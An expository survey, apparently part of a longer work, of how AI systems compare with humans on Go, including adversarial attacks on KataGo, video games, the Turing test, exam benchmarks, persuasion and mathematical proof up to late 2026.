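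An early attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing when it was still behind under the computer scoring rules. Many Go players would call that a technicality, so the team blocked the trick and trained a new attacker. This one lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing well beyond the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

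The attacker is a poor player and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied its games and used its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat anyone.

This makes a single rating misleading. Under the usual formula, a player who wins 97% of games against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it, yet amateurs beat that player and KataGo beats the amateurs. KataGo is superhuman at beating people who are trying to play good Go, but not at withstanding every legal way of playing. Jonathan Schaeffer's team could promise that their draughts program would withstand any legal play only because they had proved it.

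KataGo fell into the trap game after game, though a beginner can learn to avoid it from a short explanation. Nobody found the weakness in three years of heavy use, and Pelrine learned the trick from a machine with privileged access to KataGo's network. Both facts make the attack less damaging to KataGo's reputation as a player.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, Wu's own, added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The second trained KataGo over nine rounds against successively newer attackers. The third replaced its type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the original type. Each defence did well against the old attackers, so the team trained new ones.

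| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used variants of the ring. The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at a low search setting, but only 4% when the program searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only itself may never encounter the ring. One remedy they suggest is to include programs meant to find weaknesses in the training, as AlphaStar's training did.

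### How professionals play now

Lee said AlphaGo made him question human creativity and realise he had to study Go more. Many professionals studied with the new programs, and researchers have tried to measure the effect.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to score each move as 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it lost compared with KataGo's choice. Move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The first move that made a game different from all earlier ones also came earlier in the game after 2016.

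The paper's figures give reason for caution about its title. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap but still left novel moves 0.09 points behind.

The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, thinks in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the gains come mostly from memorised openings. Shin's study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and an earlier study by a related team found no improvement after that point. Shin's team tested for memorisation by looking at positions that had never occurred before, and still found gains. The blogger replies that Go players memorise patterns one corner at a time, so a whole board can be new even when every part of it is familiar. In one of the blogger's own games, the position was new from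 move 7, yet both players were still following memorised patterns at move 36.

That is a strong objection to the tests, but it doesn't show that professionals haven't improved, since playing a better opening from memory is still an improvement. The scoring may also hide gains later in the game, when one side is often so far ahead that a mistake hardly changes its winning chances.

AI does seem to have caused whatever improvement there was. *Computers and chess masters* describes a comparison in which players doing military service in South Korea, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, found that the gains came once players could see a program's reasoning and not just its moves. The essayist Karlsson looked at how players use these tools and doubts that explanation.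 The effect on openings was smaller than Ke's remark suggests. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,000 human games played since 1600 and found that AI had disrupted the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly.

### General models at games they were not built for

Language models such as GPT and Claude learn mainly from text, unlike the programs that DeepMind and OpenAI built for particular games. People began using games to test how far the models' abilities extended. In August 2025 the data-science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, close to the 1239 rating that MacHack, a program that could only play chess, had in 1967.

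*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, role-playing games from the 1990s, became popular tests of AI models because they require planning over many hours but are easy for children. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* in May 2025 after 813 hours, while people need about 26. It used software, written by an independent engineer, that described the screen in text and helped it keep track of the map. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Red* that August, also with helper software. In November 2026 the programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot (2026), wrote in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* that models had "finally" beaten *Red*. Whether they had already done so in 2025 depends on how much help is allowed.

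Jev is a program that plays by picking from a list of choices and is not a language model. Its developer says it finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week (Downing 2026, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*). But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave it advice when it got stuck, so the two share the credit.

By September 2026 a general model could play with much less help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in 24 hours for $571 in computing charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Benchmark.pl's *GPT 6 nauczyło się grać w Portala* (2026) adds that it watched the screen and solved the puzzles with no human assistance. A person usually finishes *Portal* in about three hours. Because the game dates from 2007, the model's training data very probably included written solutions.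 Puzzles with undisclosed rules, such as the interactive ones in ARC-AGI, are meant to remove that advantage.

In December 2026 a team led by Weihao Tan at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released Lumine 2, which finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, calls this faster than the average player's time of about 27.3 hours. That average comes from a website that tracks completion times, and people often play such games slowly because they enjoy them. Lumine 2 also had more preparation than GPT-6 Astra, since Tan's team trained a general language model on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games.

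## Conversation and examinations as tests, 1950–2026

Unlike a game of Go, a conversation does not end with a winner. To use conversation as a test, Alan Turing adapted a scoring method from a parlour game.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place, so the machine is compared with a man pretending to be a woman. Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man. This version is closer to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and says which is which.

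Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which means it would fool at least 30% of interrogators. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure was only a prediction, though many people have taken it as the pass mark. Turing was more cautious about a longer and freer test. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* quotes him in a 1952 BBC discussion as saying that it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

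Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant anyone to run the game. Gonçalves reads it as a thought experiment, because Turing describes four versions with different players and never says how many interrogators to use. Turing answered the suggestion that the game be tried at once by saying he was asking whether "imaginable computers" would do well, not existing ones. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda for taking machine intelligence seriously. But Turing also called the game a test, and wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from doing the experiment at the end of the century. In the BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the interrogator with a jury that would judge many times. He seems to have used the game as an argument in 1950, when no machine could play it, while expecting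 others to run it later. Those who did had to choose many of the conditions themselves, because he had left them open.

### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations without knowing anything about their subject. It looked for keywords and applied the rules attached to them (Weizenbaum 1966). If somebody typed "You never listen to me", one rule picked out the words between "you" and "me", and another put them into a ready-made sentence: "What makes you think I never listen to you?" If the program found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on". Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions, a role in which ignorance of the world seems natural.

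Some users confided in ELIZA and wanted to be alone with it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted to study how people come to credit a program with understanding, not to build a talking machine. Another programmer's copy spread over the early computer network, and researchers came to treat it as AI. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), when researchers got the original code running again, it reproduced the published conversation that made ELIZA famous with two differences, so that conversation was genuine or very nearly so.

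The businessman Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for programs that imitate people, which ran from 1991 to 2019. It offered $25,000 for fooling half the judges in typed conversation and $100,000 for a harder version. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) records that no program won either prize. The best entrant each year received a smaller one. PC Therapist, a program in ELIZA's style, won the first three contests. In 1995 Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* traces such contests back to Weizenbaum, who had called his ELIZA experiment a striking form of Turing's test. According to the paper, Weizenbaum shifted attention from whether machines could be intelligent to how easily people are misled.

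In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test by convincing 10 of 30 judges. The organisers had used Turing's forecast as the pass mark. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its odd answers to youth or poor English. Hernández-Orallo found the result no better than earlier ones from the Loebner Prize. Thirty judges are too few to show much. ELIZA fooled 23% of judges in a later experiment, and a program with that success rate would fool at least 10 of 30 judges about 13% of the time.

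### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran much larger tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that their best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) put the figures at 54% and 67%. The judges in these tests talked to one partner at a time, so they could not compare a person and a program directly.

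Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used all three players. 126 students and 158 paid online workers took turns as judges and as the humans being judged. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time, in separate windows, and had five minutes to pick the person. Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the program half the time.

Some programs received only a short prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which judges took the program for the human.

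| Program | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, both newer models still exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast, so by his own measure it had come true by 2025, 25 years late. His guess of at least a hundred years for an unrestricted test may be far too long.

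ELIZA was there to check that the judges were paying attention. They usually recognized it as a machine, though some thought it too rude to be an AI. This reasoning shows that judges compared each witness with their idea of a machine as well as their idea of a person.

The persona's effect is the main reason to be cautious about the result. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* says that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, which would seem to rule out a prompt about slang. Turing warned against building a machine's answers into it in advance, but his words do not support so strict a rule. He wrote in 1950 that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, and said in 1952 that it could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. Jones and Bergen add that every program needs instructions of some kind. The persona does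 not invalidate the pass, but it means the models needed a person to tell them what would be convincing.

The judges asked few of the questions Turing had in mind. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), reports that they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since nobody doubts that AI can answer many questions better than people.

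### Longer games and other languages

Temtsin and colleagues objected to the time limit. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and no limit, and only one judge mistook it for the person. They concluded that claims of a pass were premature. But GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that had passed, and GPT-4o without a persona had also failed with a five-minute limit, so the failure may be due more to the model than to the lack of a time limit.

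Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly by repeating their experiment with 15-minute games. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%. LLaMa-3.1 had won 65% against online workers in the shorter games, so extra time may help judges a little, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody has shown that these models would pass an hour of questioning by experts.

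Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which is scarce in training data and whose everyday form differs greatly from the written one. They registered that prediction before 36 people played the game with ChatGPT 5.2. Of the judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Colloquial Finnish misled them most often, because they took it as a sign of a person. There were too few games to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart, but the result clearly went against the prediction. Bergen had suggested that models might not know what it takes to seem human, but this one apparently did, since it wrote its own persona and the researchers added only a rule about length.

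Turing had specified typed messages so that tone of voice would not give the players away, and speech was harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners recognised conversations between a person and a machine 84% of the time. Programs can also act as judges, and the best model in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) picked the human dialogue out of a pair about 78% of the time.

Wellyanto and colleagues have since proposed a game they consider harder than Turing's, in which a program impersonates a particular person. They did not deny that models do well at Turing's. Their program drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. The researcher's acquaintances picked the program over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real researcher over the program in 13 of 20. Both results could be due to chance.

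### A pass with little fuss

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 caused a far greater stir than GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test in 2025. By then hundreds of millions of people had chatted with language models, so a report that one could hold a five-minute conversation did not surprise them. The public had also heard an earlier announcement that Goostman had passed.

Many researchers had stopped caring about the test long before a program could pass it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2014 that passing it "means little" for AI, a remark quoted in *AI from concrete to abstract* (2020). He and Minsky cannot fairly be accused of abandoning the test because a machine had passed it. In 2023, when the programs they tested still fell short of people, Jones and Bergen wrote that judges relied mainly on style and social manner, and that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass.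 Bergen's later comments are consistent with that.

People who treated conversation as proof of a mind, then dropped that standard once programs could converse, are harder to excuse. Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, who had pressed Turing to make language the standard, died before then, so nobody can say whether they would have kept it.

### Searle's Chinese room

One objection to the test would apply even if programs passed it perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in Chinese writing, and an English rule book tells him which characters to send back, based only on their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes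 that running the program does not make it understand Chinese. He later denied that Deep Blue knew it was playing chess.

He later set out the argument in premises:

1. Programs are formal, meaning that they handle symbols by their shape and not by what they mean.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about something.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not, by itself, enough to produce meaning.
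4. Therefore running a program is not, by itself, enough to have a mind.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most critics attack the third, for which the room is Searle's main evidence.

According to the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored characters, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

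Defenders of the systems reply say this does not follow. Suppose a clerk memorises a chess program written entirely in numbers and carries it out in his head. He could beat a good player without knowing that he is playing chess. In the same way, the process in the man's head might understand Chinese without his knowing it. Searle would reply that playing chess only requires producing the right moves, whereas understanding requires more than producing the right answers. He often pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm does not get anyone wet.

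The disagreement therefore comes down to whether understanding is more like chess, which exists wherever the right process does, or like rain, which a simulation does not produce. The Chinese room cannot settle this, because anyone who thinks the right process is enough will say that the whole room understands. Paul and Patricia Churchland also questioned the intuition behind the thought experiment in 1990. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but that does not refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves, because the magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. A man shuffling slips of paper might be just as misleading a picture of a program with billions of steps.

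In 1980 Searle considered programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant, and he granted them perfect answers for the sake of argument. Better performance therefore gives him no reason to abandon his argument, and the argument does not predict that machines will fail at any task.

### Why benchmarks need replacing

Examinations are easier to mark than conversations, and AI researchers have relied on them far more. They publish a benchmark and test some people on it for comparison. Programs' scores then improve quickly, while other researchers find mistakes in the answer key or discover that the questions were in the programs' training data. Once scores approach the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best programs, and researchers write a harder one.

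In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, estimated human error mainly from one trained person, who got 5.1% of 1,500 pictures wrong. A second person, with less practice, had a 12% error rate. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its paper's title, though it cautioned that the result did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

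The comparison depended on what counted as a human mistake. Of the first person's 76 errors, 18 came from not realising that a category existed. Without those, the error rate would have been 3.9%, lower than that of Microsoft's program. Another Microsoft program beat even that rate before the end of the year, with 3.57%. The same year, the organisers barred the Chinese company Baidu for 12 months because its team had submitted results to the test server at least 200 times, when the limit was two a week. Repeated submissions let a team tune its program to the hidden answers. Researchers later estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. The contest ended in 2017.

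Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed Winograd schemas in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test that would be harder to pass by trickery. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, or, in a second version, too small. People know at once that "it" is the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. Because the two versions differ by one word, they hoped that programs could not solve them by spotting patterns in text. They suggested that anything answering correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

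The best program in a 2016 Winograd Schema contest got 58% right, not far above chance. By 2019 programs trained on tens of thousands of similar questions had passed 90%, about the human level. Davis and Morgenstern, who had earlier backed the test, later helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepted the result but denied that the programs had common sense. They had reasons to revise their view, since other researchers had found that some questions gave the answer away through word associations, and that language models did much worse when scoring required both sentences of a pair to be right. That evidence concerned the programs of the time and does not show that later ones lacked common sense.

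In claims based on professional examinations, the comparison with humans is often the doubtful part. In March 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar examination, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that this put it around the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) compared the same score with different test-takers.

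| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Essay percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, many of them resitting | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The revision corrects an exaggerated claim, but GPT-4 would still have passed. Its score near the middle of those who qualify as lawyers is also a fairer basis for comparing it with working lawyers. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and the table is useful mainly as a warning about percentiles.

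Humanity's Last Exam was meant to be a lasting test of AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. They accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set, which was low partly because of this selection.

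In June 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, still presented the exam as the test that mattered. By November, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The rise of 66 points in under two years is enormous, but it overstates the gain in what the models know by themselves, because the early scores came from models working without tools. No person could match that breadth, since nobody specializes in more than a few of the subjects, but specialists might still beat the model in their own.

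This exam's answer key also had problems. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers put the share of doubtful answers in those fields at about 18%. They have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on that set in October, so it may soon be replaced.

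Phan and colleagues said in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not show artificial general intelligence or the ability to do research. People who repeat that caution now are therefore not changing the standard.

### Persuasion

Examinations leave out much of what people do with language, including changing each other's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

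Canvassers are a much stronger human standard than the tired online workers behind many benchmarks, and because donating costs money, the second result does not rest only on what people say they believe. The comparison also avoids some of the Turing test's difficulties, because a machine can persuade people who know that it is a machine. However, canvassers normally work on doorsteps and in the street, and beating them in another setting would not show that AI would beat them there. Success at persuasion also does not show that the arguments were sound, since people can be persuaded of false things.

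## Mathematical proof, 1956–2026

In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. He, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved known theorems. In January 1956, before the program had run on a computer, Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas.

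### The Logic Theorist

The program worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It had the book's axioms and a few rules for getting from one statement to another. It could replace a letter with any expression, rewrite "not-A or B" as "if A, then B", and conclude B from A and "if A, then B".

Theorem 2.01 says that if p implies not-p, then p is false. The program proved it like this:

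1. Start from the axiom "if (A or A), then A".
2. Put not-p in place of A: "if (not-p or not-p), then not-p".
3. Rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "if p, then not-p", which gives the theorem.

For harder theorems, the Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A, then B" and tried to prove A instead. This could create more subproblems, so the program tried to match only expressions that looked similar enough.

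The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, one of them with a shorter proof than the book's. Simon and Newell called this thinking because the program searched much as a student might, trying plausible steps and avoiding hopeless ones.

The logician Hao Wang was not impressed by the Logic Theorist. In 1958 he wrote a program that proved more than 200 theorems from the same book in under three minutes of computing, using a fixed procedure that settles any statement of this kind. Such procedures exist because each letter can only be true or false, so theorem 2.01, for example, has only two cases to check. Wang had good reason to think less of the theorems, since he had shown that proving them takes no insight. But his program did not settle whether the Logic Theorist searched for proofs as people do, which was the question its makers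 cared about most.

### Maps and equations

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border differ. If some maps needed five colours, one with the fewest countries could not contain a country with exactly three neighbours. Otherwise one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours had not used.

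Appel and Haken extended this argument to larger clusters of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of 1,936 clusters. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours checking that none of the clusters could occur in such a counterexample.

Hardly anyone described the checking as reasoning. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the result was not even a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey all of it. Appel and Haken made a stronger claim for a program that had helped them compile the list. They wrote in *Scientific American* in 1977 that it had begun to combine the tricks they had taught it into strategies cleverer than their own, and that in a sense it had "surpassed its creators" in some of the intellectual work. This was only their impression, but they knew the program better than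 anyone.

Twenty years later a computer found a proof that people could read. In 1933 the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the rules that govern "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference to "or". With + for "or" and n for "not", the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Ordinary logic obeys this equation, because the left side means "x or y, and also x or not-y", which is true exactly when x is. The hard part was showing that anything obeying the three equations obeys all the other rules. Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, had failed to do it.

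In October 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory searched for eight days, deriving new equations from old ones, until it reached a condition that Steve Winker had already shown was enough to prove the Robbins conjecture. The *New York Times* reported that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", because the program had succeeded where able people had failed. However, the program was only substituting expressions into equations, and Winker had given it a target.

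The theorem was new, so it met part of Simon's forecast, 29 years late. Its importance is doubtful, because few mathematicians outside logic had heard of the problem.

### From the Olympiad to First Proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems, worth 42 points in total, over two days. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them and scored 35, exactly enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such scores depend heavily on the conditions, since students would do better if they had several days or could hand in only the best of many attempts.

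A year later AFP (2026), in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100%. Seven of the 666 students did too, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). The systems therefore tied with the best students and could not have beaten them, since 100% is the maximum score.

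In June 2026 a project called First Proof tested AI systems on something closer to a mathematician's own work. It posed ten problems that researchers had recently solved but not published, so no solutions could be in the training data. Husain reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that anonymous experts marked the answers of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems. None matched a top human mathematician. The systems also made factual errors despite instructions to double-check their references.

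The human standard was demanding, because some researcher had already solved each problem. Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, two of the strongest systems, did not officially take part because the organisers could not verify that they would work without human help. The results therefore assessed four systems fairly but were a poor guide to what the companies had in their laboratories.

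### Four famous problems

In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. This was one form of a Millennium Prize Problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts settling 372 open problems. Its model had solved under 10% of the problems given to it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (2026), but no mathematician has solved close to 372 open problems.

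Four of the autumn's results settled problems that mathematicians had cared about for decades or longer.

| Problem | Answer | Released in 2026 | Produced by | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | True | 6 October | OpenAI model | Paper and Lean code |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | 20 November | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude | Lean code only |
| VP ≠ VNP | True | 23 November | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Papers and Lean code |
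| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | False | 4 December | OpenAI model | Six papers, with Lean code for the main result |

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the clues can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge family of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture also has implications for the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that no fast method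 can guarantee more unless every problem in the family has a fast method.

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an equivalent statement about prime numbers. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, there would be about 78,628 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498. The difference of 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. The hypothesis says that however far one counts, the difference never grows much faster than the square root.

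According to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, any four-dimensional space that can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing can also be turned into it smoothly, with no creases along the way. OpenAI's papers construct "exotic" spheres that can be turned into the ordinary sphere without tearing, but not smoothly. Mathematicians had already settled the other forms of Henri Poincaré's conjecture, including the three-dimensional one, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

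### Determinants and permanents

VP ≠ VNP is easier to examine closely, because it concerns two sums that differ only in their signs. Take this grid of numbers, which Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses as an example:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

In a 3×3 grid filled with the numbers 1 to 9 in order, there are six ways to pick three numbers so that no two share a row or a column. Multiplying the numbers in each set gives 45, 48, 72, 84, 96 and 105. The permanent is the sum of these products, 450. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts three of them: 45 − 48 − 72 + 84 + 96 − 105 = 0.

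A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, too many to add up one by one. For the determinant there is a shortcut, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 4 times the top row from the middle row, and 7 times the top row from the bottom row, gives:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| 0 | −6 | −12 |

The determinant is still 0, and the zeros in the first column leave much less to calculate. Repeating this on a 20-by-20 grid takes only a few thousand multiplications. But the permanent changes from 450 to 72, so the shortcut doesn't work for permanents.

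In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut for the permanent exists, at least among methods that only add and multiply. A method counts as a shortcut if the number of operations for an n-by-n grid stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Fortnow on the blog he shares with William Gasarch, gives the lower bound in Anthropic's proof, which is

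2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant c. The exponent on the right keeps growing as n does, so the number of operations eventually overtakes every fixed power. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and gives a slightly weaker bound. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which is far more than either bound, so the exact cost is still unknown.

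According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, an ambitious programme that two mathematicians had designed with this question in mind. AI found a route, partly using an old tool, that specialists had not found in more than forty years.

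### What a Lean check establishes

Lean's central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Three of OpenAI's October papers, all without Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error. Aaronson wrote that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains the limits of checking proofs this way. He would ask whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean's kernel.

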